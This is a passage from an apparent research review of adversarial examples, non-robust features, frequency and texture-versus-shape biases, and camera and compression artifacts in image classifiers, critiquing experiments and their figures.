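A two-class example shows how this could affect the experiment. Suppose a visible feature scores +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move the score by 0.1. Code the labels the same way, as +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". With random labels, the average product of label and score is 0 before the attack and 0.1 afterwards. A network that learns this weak link will classify unaltered cats and dogs perfectly, because the feature is at full strength in those images. With the fixed shift, a cat labelled "dog" still scores 0.9 after the attack, so the average is −0.9 and the network learns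 to link the visible feature to the wrong class.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, trained a linear model on them alone using the relabelled images, and tested it on the original test set. The model's accuracy was 23.5% with random labels and 6.81% with the fixed shift. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because non-linear visible features could leak as well. He compares it with 88%, which is the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger part of the random-label result than his comparison suggests.

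The fixed-shift result is stronger evidence. A score below 10% means the visible features Goh tested would have lowered the new network's accuracy, yet the network reached 43.7%. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also identifies a flaw in the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile one that predicts nothing meets the definition. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agrees but points out that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-shift result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and a model would still learn the wrong label from the useful part.

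### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network without containing anything another network can learn from. He trained a target network f and ten further networks f₁ to f₁₀, all of them ResNet-18s that differed in their random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, he searched for a small change that lowered

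$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

where L(f, x, t) is the loss of network f on image x with label t. The search pushes the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. If a pattern really predicts the class, most of the networks should have learned it, and changing it would raise the second term.

The attack succeeded against the target network more than 98% of the time. When the total length of the perturbation was limited, only 1.7% of the examples also made a freshly trained network choose the target class, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with the new examples. The network trained on them gave the true label for 2.8% of the test images and the shifted label for 70.8%, so it had learned little except to match visible content to the wrong labels.

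Some adversarial examples therefore exploit blind spots in a particular network. Nakkiran also showed that a network can become easy to fool even when its training data contains no fragile patterns. He trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish nearly black from nearly white images, with 10% of the labels wrong. After it had fitted the wrong labels, changes of 0.01, on a scale where black and white were 2 apart, altered almost all its answers. So being easy to fool doesn't show that a network has learned invisible patterns from its data.

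Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They saw the failed learning as further support for their account, since a new network learned nothing from the same examples that didn't transfer between networks. Nakkiran's result works well as a control because his perturbations were as closely tied to the target network as ordinary ones. Training on another network's weaknesses is therefore not enough for a new network to learn to classify real photographs.

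### Agreement among separately trained networks

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned the difference in transfer into a measure. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. For an image x and its attacked version x′, the score is

$$\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

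Here f̃ is the average output of the four networks and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' output as much as replacing the image with one from another class would. A score near 0 means that the attack fooled only the network it targeted, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs".

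They first repeated the earlier experiments. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed shift, while networks trained on non-transferring examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%. The main contrast remains clear, although 33.4% is ten points below the original fixed-shift accuracy of 43.7%.

They also tested whether adversarial examples still work after the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used during training. These augmentations encourage a network to learn patterns that don't depend on an exact position or tint, so an attack that uses such patterns should still work after augmentation. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original image's label 85.7% of the time.

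The contrast suggests that ordinary attacks exploit stable patterns and that adversarial bugs depend on precise pixel values. Ordinary attacks also may not depend mainly on the highest frequencies, because most still worked after a small rotation, which usually blurs the finest detail. But these attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit, and weaker perturbations might survive rotation less often.

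The mix of the two kinds depends strongly on the size of the attack. Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% had a score below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual limit. Nearly all successful attacks at that limit therefore also change how the other networks respond to the image.

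Agreement between networks doesn't prove that a pattern belongs to the data, since networks with the same design and training could share a weakness. The relabelling experiments strengthen the evidence by showing that new networks can learn something from the transferable examples that works on unaltered images. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuous spectrum.

Their measure also gives reason to doubt that the companion experiment removed non-robust features thoroughly. They rebuilt its training set and trained a network on it, and most of the successful attacks of size 8/255 again used patterns shared between networks. The network's accuracy under attacks of this size was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. With ordinary training, the network apparently learned non-robust features even from images meant to contain only robust ones.

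How useful the patterns are may depend on what a network is trained to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use for self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. They therefore call the features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they are useful for some kinds of training but not others. The relabelling experiments barely test whether the features are also shortcuts in the sense that they fail on new photographs.

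### Whether non-robust means high-frequency

A calculation for linear features makes it look reasonable to equate non-robust with high-frequency. Let f(x) = w·x/σ, where w is a pattern of length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of w·x across images, with the average image subtracted. An attacker who can change the image by a length of up to ε can move w·x by at most ε, so the feature's average under attack is

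$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

Goh gives a more general form of this result. A pattern's usefulness before the attack can't exceed 1, because the scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the earlier rough calculation for planted patterns, σ was about 0.11 for a one-pixel checkerboard and 2.2 for a difference in brightness between the left and right halves of an image. An attack of length 0.5 therefore reduces the checkerboard's usefulness by about 4.5 and the brightness difference's by 0.23. Even a checkerboard that predicted every label would be non-robust, while the brightness difference could easily be robust.

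Whether a pattern is non-robust depends on how much images vary along it. Its spatial frequency matters only because images vary more at some frequencies than at others. Photographs also vary little along some broad colour patterns, so even a pattern with a very low spatial frequency can be non-robust.

A pattern can also be fragile without being useful. When Goh plotted linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, the high-frequency ones were both less robust and less useful. No single feature was clearly both useful and fragile, but he could make one by adding up many fragile features that were each weakly related to the label. A useful non-robust feature may therefore be spread over many frequencies.

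The perturbation frequencies that most affect a deep network's output vary with the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured these frequencies for ordinarily trained networks in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. On CIFAR-10 they were mostly high, whereas Yin and colleagues had found a roughly even spread. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet, they were low to middle. The difference between datasets remained when the researchers used another architecture, used a different type of attack or shrank the larger images, so image size alone doesn't explain it.

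Maiya and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed frequencies during training. Randomly dropping 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The relabelling experiment still worked on both Restricted ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues didn't report the spectra of their perturbations, but if the ImageNet ones followed the usual pattern, many of the useful non-robust features were not especially high-frequency.

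For more direct evidence, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only frequencies up to about 8 cycles in each direction. The network reached 92.03% accuracy on unfiltered test images but only 0.05% under attacks of 8/255, compared with 51.69% for an adversarially trained network. The attack's perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, so it was not mainly exploiting fine detail that the network had never learned to ignore. Removing high frequencies from the training images left the network just as easy to fool.

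In the same experiments, adding only the high-frequency part of a perturbation to an intact image did more damage than adding only the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100. Both parts did harm on both datasets. The two datasets have images of the same size and similar type, so those properties don't determine which frequencies do more damage.

The frequencies an attack relies on may also depend on the network's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked CIFAR-10 images and then filtered them. As the filter let through progressively higher frequencies, convolutional networks' accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero. For transformers, the attack lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points even when only low and middle frequencies remained. They conclude that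 attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

This is less convincing for the convolutional networks because they classify strongly filtered images badly even without an attack, so an attack can remove little accuracy. Adding part of a perturbation to an intact image avoids this problem, and in that test the perturbation's low frequencies were harmful too.

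Recent results for larger models also show no fixed frequency range that networks depend on or that attacks require. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, though architecture could explain part of the difference. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks on vision-language models succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones.

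Some researchers still equate non-robust features with high-frequency ones. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define non-robust features as subtle high-frequency patterns and look for their effects in unaltered ImageNet images. They selected 2,140 images that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified and an adversarially trained one classified correctly. When they removed all frequencies beyond radius 50, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these images correctly, which they take as a sign that fine detail had misled it.

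Selecting these images makes such a recovery likely, because accuracy on them starts at zero and can only rise. Many were probably borderline cases whose classification any small change could alter. Cropping 2% of the image moved 738 of the 2,140 out of the group and brought in 873 others.

Zhang and colleagues' next test is more informative because it moves fine detail from one image to another. They combined the high-frequency parts of the misclassified images with the low-frequency parts of images that both networks had classified correctly. The hybrids received the misclassified image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of its original image. A simpler possibility is that detail beyond radius 50 had little influence on the original wrong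 answers.

### When visible content and non-robust patterns disagree

Engstrom and colleagues say that non-robust features "can be preferred over robust ones in natural settings". They base this on the fixed-shift experiment, which sets the two against each other. In that training set, images labelled "deer" show cats but contain non-robust patterns typical of deer. For a network trained on these images, the visible content of an unaltered cat image points to "deer" and its non-robust patterns point to "cat". The table shows how often networks' predictions on CIFAR-10 matched each cue.

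| Attack used to build the training set | True label (non-robust patterns) | Shifted label (visible content) |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, total length 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, total length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |

The outcome depends on the attack. Nakkiran's 8/255 perturbations transferred to new networks 52.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for those of length 2.5, so the 8/255 perturbations probably contained less of the shared patterns that a new network could learn.

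Even if networks consistently followed either the non-robust patterns or the visible content, that wouldn't establish a preference, because the two were not equally available. The attack had strengthened the non-robust patterns until the original network classified the image as the target class, while the visible content kept its natural strength. Like Nakkiran's observation that the same perturbations can poison correctly labelled data, the result shows how networks respond to patterns that an optimiser has made easy to learn.

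The method also compares robust patterns with non-robust ones, not coarse patterns with fine ones. To test the preference claim this way, an experimenter would have to confine the perturbations to chosen frequency bands and match the bands for predictive value and availability.

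## Texture, shape and low-frequency shortcuts

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Utku Şirin and colleagues studied six tasks in which texture plays a large part: classifying tissue slides, textiles, ground surfaces, galaxies and satellite images of land, and telling real pictures from AI-generated ones. On four of the six, networks became more accurate when the experimenters removed the coarsest content from the images. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if networks generally preferred fine detail, since that preference should be clearest where fine detail defines the classes, as in telling one fabric from another.

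### Removing the coarsest waves

Şirin and colleagues split each image with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. Apart from a constant factor, its coefficients for one colour channel of an n by n image are

$$C(u,v)=\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}x(a,b)\cos\frac{\pi u(2a+1)}{2n}\cos\frac{\pi v(2b+1)}{2n}$$

The wave for C(u, v) completes u/2 cycles across the image and v/2 cycles down it. This transform in effect mirrors the image at its edges instead of joining opposite edges, so a gradient from light to dark doesn't create an artificial jump.

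Coefficients with the same u + v lie on one diagonal of the grid. The experimenters removed one diagonal after another, starting with C(0,0), the sum of all the pixels. At each step, they filtered the training and test images in the same way and trained a new ResNet-50.

Removing the lowest diagonals raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the comparison dataset, the gain was 0.6%, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.3%. Removing high frequencies barely changed accuracy on tissue slides and ground surfaces. On textiles and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell noticeably only once few low frequencies remained. Even on tasks that people would solve by looking at fine patterns, the finest detail added little to the coarser bands.

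To measure what an ordinarily trained network used, Şirin and colleagues removed one diagonal at a time, only from the test images, and attributed the drop in accuracy to that diagonal. On the texture tasks, the lowest few diagonals accounted for most of the accuracy. The lowest diagonal contributed 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on tissue slides, and more when the images were smaller. On CIFAR-10, the 22 lowest diagonals contributed about equally.

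These percentages probably overstate how much the networks relied on the lowest diagonal. If an image has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, deleting C(0,0) shifts every pixel by two and a half standard deviations. Part of the fall may therefore come from unfamiliar input, as in other tests that filter only the test images. The gains after retraining don't have this problem.

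### How little the filter has to remove

For textiles, removing 17 diagonals, or 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel, gave the best result. The coarsest remaining waves along the rows and columns have about eight cycles across the image, each roughly 26 pixels long. They count as "higher-frequency" in this study, but many filters in earlier sections would have treated them as coarse. For CIFAR-10, removing six diagonals, or 21 of 1,024 coefficients, gave the best result.

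Even less was often enough to produce most of the gain. The table gives ordinary accuracy for two of the tasks, and each row is an average over six training settings. ViT-Small is a transformer, and SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent.

| Network and task | Nothing removed | One diagonal removed | Best average with up to eight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with SGD, ground surfaces | 69.0% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
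| ResNet-50 with Adam, ground surfaces | 69.7% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, tissue slides | 78.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| ViT-Small, ground surfaces | 57.5% | 60.7% | 62.1% |

The lowest diagonal contains one coefficient per channel. Removing it subtracts the picture's average red, green and blue values, three numbers out of 150,528, and leaves every pattern within the picture intact. In the first three rows, this removal alone produced about nine-tenths of the largest gain. The last row is less informative because accuracy before any removal ranged from 35% to 64%, depending on the training settings.

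The way the ground-surface pictures were taken may explain this result. For *Differential Angular Imaging for Material Recognition*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used a robot to photograph each surface in four combinations of weather and light, from 18 directions and at three exposure times. Brightness therefore varies widely within a class for reasons unrelated to the material. Most classes also contain only 4 to 14 physical surfaces, so average colour could match the labels by chance in the training set but not in the test set. Subtracting each picture's average colour removes both problems.

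On this reading, the gain comes mainly from removing lighting variation. Şirin and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the lowest frequencies as background features "such as shading or camera effects". One could test it by training on unfiltered images with randomly varied brightness and colour. If that produced the same gain, the networks' problem would be lighting, and filtering would be only one of several remedies.

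Rescaling may also have contributed. The experimenters normalised each filtered training set by its own mean and standard deviation, so removing the strongest component increased the contrast of everything else and made faint patterns more available to the network.

Whatever the mechanism, the networks trained on whole images had learned a worse rule than the data allowed. Removing information cannot help an ideal classifier, but these networks improved without the coarsest content. This is good evidence that coarse content can make a network's predictions worse even when finer content is enough for better ones.

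Removing low frequencies improved ordinary accuracy in 10 of 12 cases across four networks and three tasks. The exceptions were two transformers trained on photographs of textiles. Those photographs show people wearing the garments, so the coarse content includes bodies and backgrounds. Şirin and colleagues suggest that transformers depend on such content more than convolutional networks do.

### Is it a shortcut?

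Şirin and colleagues say a network has a low-frequency shortcut when its accuracy depends disproportionately on the lowest frequencies and removing them improves accuracy on ordinary test images. This departs from the usual definition, because a cue that lowers accuracy even on those images is closer to overfitting.

The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about whether low frequencies are a shortcut for galaxies and satellite images. Networks on both tasks depended heavily on low frequencies. Removing those frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised average accuracy on corrupted images by as much as 3% to 7%. Şirin and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are not a shortcut in these tasks. Under the usual definition, though, these tasks are the better candidates for a shortcut, because low frequencies help on ordinary images and hurt on corrupted ones.

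Among the changed conditions, removing low frequencies helped most in simulated fog. Fog lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by as much as 70%, and filtering raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. But fog mainly alters low frequencies, so the filter also removes much of the fog from the test images. The improvement combines the effects of cleaner images and a change in what the network learned, and the experiment can't separate them. Under blur, which damages fine detail, removing low frequencies helped in some cases and hurt in others.

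The NICO++ dataset provides a more realistic test, with photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. When Şirin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four settings and tested it on one of the other two, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one case and 4% in the other. Seven other combinations of settings showed similar improvements.

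They attribute these gains to coarse background cues that accompany particular classes. That may be right, but the settings also differ in overall brightness and colour. A network can fail in dim light because every picture is darker than those it learned from, even if darkness never predicted a class. Removing only the average colour would show how much of the gain comes from this difference. The result therefore supports the claim that coarse content is harmful, but it doesn't establish that this content was a shortcut.

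A similar doubt applies to a test with AI-generated pictures. A network learned to recognise pictures from the image generator Midjourney and was then tested on pictures from another generator, Glide. Removing low frequencies improved its accuracy by up to 25%. But the network is meant to rely on subtle, low-level differences between real and generated pictures, so the task requires it to use fine detail.

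Şirin and colleagues got mixed results with large pretrained models, which they kept frozen while training only a final linear layer on the filtered images. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies improved DINOv2's ordinary accuracy by up to 1.5% and its accuracy on corrupted images by up to 4%. The accuracy of its successor DINOv3, which has about ten times as many weights, held steady at first and then declined. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply.

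On tissue slides, accuracy also fell sharply for CONCH, a pathology model trained on images and text, but at first held steady for Hibou-L, a pathology model trained on images alone. Without the lowest frequencies, accuracy rose from 84% to 88% for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, above CONCH's 82% on whole images and close to Hibou-L's 90%.

Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP and CONCH are heavily biased towards low frequencies. The evidence is weaker than for the ResNet-50, because the frozen layers of CLIP and CONCH were trained on unfiltered images and couldn't adapt to filtered ones. Part of their drop in performance may just reflect unfamiliar input.

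### The cue-conflict test

Research on texture bias seems to suggest the opposite. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which alters an image until its texture statistics match those of a second image while roughly preserving its layout. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures to produce 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 categories.

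The score counts only answers that name one of the two categories. If a viewer gives the shape's category n_s times and the texture's category n_t times, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, which means that it followed texture in 77.9% of the answers counted. VGG-16 scored 17.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images. The architecture can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, and its usual reliance on texture depends on the training images.

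Cue conflict is an imperfect test of the preference claim because its two cues, which indicate different labels, aren't equally available. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies much more of the picture than the shape does. Colours and pieces of outline are also transferred with the texture. The comparison with people is also flawed, because the participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

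The size of the textured area seems to matter. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the background texture in such images, and every model tested preferred shape once the background no longer influenced the answer.

Many of the images are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose from all their usual labels instead of the 16 categories. On average, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers named neither. The shape bias score leaves out these answers, so a network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time.

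### Why texture is not the same as high frequency

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. The definition doesn't mention scale. Fur fits this definition, but so do many bottles standing side by side, which they used as one of their textures for the category "bottle". If five bottles span the picture, the pattern repeats five times across it, which is a low spatial frequency.

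A texture's spatial frequency depends on the distance from which it is photographed. When a photographer moves closer to a zebra until it appears twice as large, the spatial frequency of its stripes halves, but the stripes are still a texture. Shape can also be fine detail, as in the spokes of a bicycle wheel, so a low-pass filter blurs the spokes as well as fine textures such as fur.

The two ideas overlap because many familiar textures, such as skin, fur and fabric, repeat over short distances, while an object's overall layout usually spans much of the picture. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) found a strong example in Imagen, an image generator they used as a classifier. Imagen had a human-like shape bias, matched people on blurred images and struggled with high-pass ones. They attribute this to the way such models learn, by removing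 noise from pictures, which encourages them to ignore fine textures.

Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of ResNet-50 networks also found that networks with a stronger shape bias tended to do better on low-pass images, relative to their accuracy on whole images. The correlation was 0.66, with clear exceptions. The network trained on repainted pictures had a much stronger shape bias than the standard network (0.81 versus 0.21) but a lower low-frequency score (0.56 versus 0.63), so learning to use shape had not made it better at using coarse content.

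Geirhos and colleagues saw the same exception in their own tests. The network trained on repainted images was more robust than the standard one to nearly every distortion except blur. They suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies, which would lead a network to rely on sharp contours to recognize shape. Whether a network has a high shape bias or a high texture bias is therefore poor evidence of how much it depends on fine detail.

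Some recent work still treats texture and high frequency as the same thing. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) describes texture bias as reliance on local, high-frequency patterns. In its tests, a ResNet-50 followed a familiar texture in 55% of images with a familiar shape and in 70% of images with an unfamiliar one. Neither figure measures spatial frequency, and the increase isn't surprising, since a network that has never learned a shape has little besides texture to use.

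### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened, instead of making cues compete. This is closer to testing the use claim than the preference claim. They compared networks with 20 people on 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but mostly preserves strong edges. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

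| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 pieces | Shuffled, 6 by 6 pieces | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Transformer (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and have no inherent texture bias. In the 6-by-6 test, each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling leaves nearly all the fine, high-frequency detail inside the pieces intact. The basic ResNet-50 still lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy, so that detail was not enough to preserve its performance. Some of the loss may come from the artificial seams between pieces,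 and the newer training methods may have included similar alterations.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the two treatments differed in strength. At nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left about half of the images' high-frequency energy, while shuffling into 6 by 6 pieces reduced two measures of shape to 21% and 15% of their original values. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling just because shuffling is the stronger treatment.

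Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct this. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that didn't come from a neural network, and computed the ratio J of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is then

$$1-\frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

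Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with smooth warping, which creates no seams. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the earlier result.

The correction also has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 clean pictures to choose the space for measuring damage and to calculate J. That space had up to 512 dimensions before a final reduction to at most 15. With so many dimensions, the categories in those pictures are easy to separate, and the measured damage may partly reflect any departure from the original 800. The researchers also acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the treatments and measurements they chose.

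Blur also damages shape when it removes texture. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, it reduced the combined shape score to 66% of its original value, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Because blur is a low-pass filter, results from it bear more directly on spatial frequency than on texture. In one setting, Jiang and colleagues used a blur with a standard deviation of two pixels, which halves the strength of waves with about 21 cycles across the picture. With this blur, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy and a CLIP transformer kept 85%. ResNet-50 evidently used content around or above this frequency, though some of the loss may come from the images being unfamiliar.

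Kim and colleagues got a more balanced result by testing shape and texture separately. They collected 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. They recorded how highly each network ranked the right label. On a scale where 0.5 means equal sensitivity to both cues, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images. Because the two cues never conflict within a picture, this test measures how well a network recognises each one, not which it would use if they did conflict.

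### What this means for a general preference

Networks don't always favour high frequencies, since those trained on ground surfaces needed help to ignore the average colour, which is a low-frequency feature. The texture results don't contradict this, because texture can be coarse and the latest tests disagree about whether networks rely on it more than on shape. A ResNet-50 also behaves very differently depending on how it is trained. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depended most on texture, those for medical images on colour, and those for everyday photographs on local shape.

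The average colour of a ground surface and the elephant skin on a cat have different spatial frequencies, but both cover the whole picture. Hermann and colleagues had already found that networks favour a cue more when it occupies a larger area or has a larger amplitude, which makes it more available. Availability can therefore explain both results even if networks don't prefer a particular frequency.

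Whether networks prefer coarse or fine patterns remains open, because neither line of research compared coarse and fine patterns that were equally predictive and equally available. In the texture tasks, the coarsest component was far stronger than the fine patterns, and the cue-conflict images did not separate the effect of texture from that of its scale or area.

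## Camera, compression and scanner traces in unaltered data

A network that identified objects from a trace left by a camera, compression or a scanner would be the clearest case of a high-frequency shortcut learned from clean data. To count as one, the trace must consist mostly of fine detail and correlate with the label because of how the images were collected. The network should also behave differently when that correlation is removed.

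### Colour fringes that reveal position

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted a network to learn about objects without human labels. They cut pairs of neighbouring 96-by-96-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and trained a convolutional network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. Someone who recognises a cat's ear can guess where its eye will be, so the task should reward knowledge of objects. They expected some shortcuts, such as matching a line or texture that runs from one patch into the next, so they left a 48-pixel gap between patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

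The network still learned a shortcut. When the researchers looked at which patches it treated as similar, they found some that shared only their location in the photograph. The cause was chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, this makes one colour channel, usually green, slightly smaller than the others and leaves green and magenta fringes along edges. The fringes depend on where the patch lies relative to the centre of the lens, so a network can use them to locate both patches without recognising anything in them.

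To measure the effect, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's absolute position. It wasn't very accurate overall, but on the best 10% of images its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta part of every pixel's colour by multiplying it by

$$B=I-\frac{a^{\top}a}{a\,a^{\top}},\qquad a=(-1,\,2,\,-1)$$

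where I is the identity matrix and a is the green–magenta direction in red, green and blue values. People can hardly see the difference, but the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321. More than half of the network's advantage over guessing had gone. Part of what remained may come from picking the images with the lowest errors, and part from legitimate cues, such as sky near the top of a picture.

A short calculation suggests that these fringes really are fine detail. If one channel is shifted by δ pixels, a wave with f cycles across n pixels and amplitude A(f) no longer cancels between the channels, and the difference has amplitude

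$$2A(f)\,\left|\sin\frac{\pi f\delta}{n}\right|\approx\frac{2\pi\delta}{n}\,f\,A(f)$$

In photographs, A(f) falls roughly as 1/f, which cancels the factor f, so the fringe has about the same amplitude at low and high frequencies. For a one-pixel sideways shift in a 96-pixel patch, only about 7% of the fringe's energy lies within 12 cycles, compared with about two-thirds of the photograph's own energy. The method in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) fits this pattern. It separates each image into brightness and colour and targets the fringes with a low-pass filter, blurring only the colour.

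A network learned this pattern from ordinary photographs, although nobody planted it and it is irrelevant to recognising objects. But the "label" was a position that the experimenters computed from the image itself, and optics tie the fringes to position in every photograph from a given lens. Object classes have no such physical link to the lens, so a classifier could use the fringes only if they happened to correlate with class, for example because photographers tended to place one kind of animal off-centre.

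### Real photographs in one format, generated ones in another

In some datasets used to train detectors of AI-generated images, compression is linked to the label because of how people assembled the data. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset of this kind. Its real pictures come from ImageNet and are JPEG files, mostly at a quality setting of 96, while its generated pictures are PNG files, which are lossless. Five other common datasets had a similar mismatch.

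JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves slight errors and faint seams between blocks, so a detector could separate the two sets by these traces. When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test pictures, ResNet-50 detectors began to classify them as real, even at quality 95. The detector trained on pictures from the generator BigGAN classified all of its compressed fakes as real.

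This alone doesn't prove that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEG, because compression might also erase the marks that the generator leaves. The researchers therefore compressed real, previously uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no generator marks. The table gives the share of these photographs that a detector trained on Midjourney pictures correctly classified as real.

| Format of the real photographs | Called real |
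|---|---|
| PNG, no compression | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

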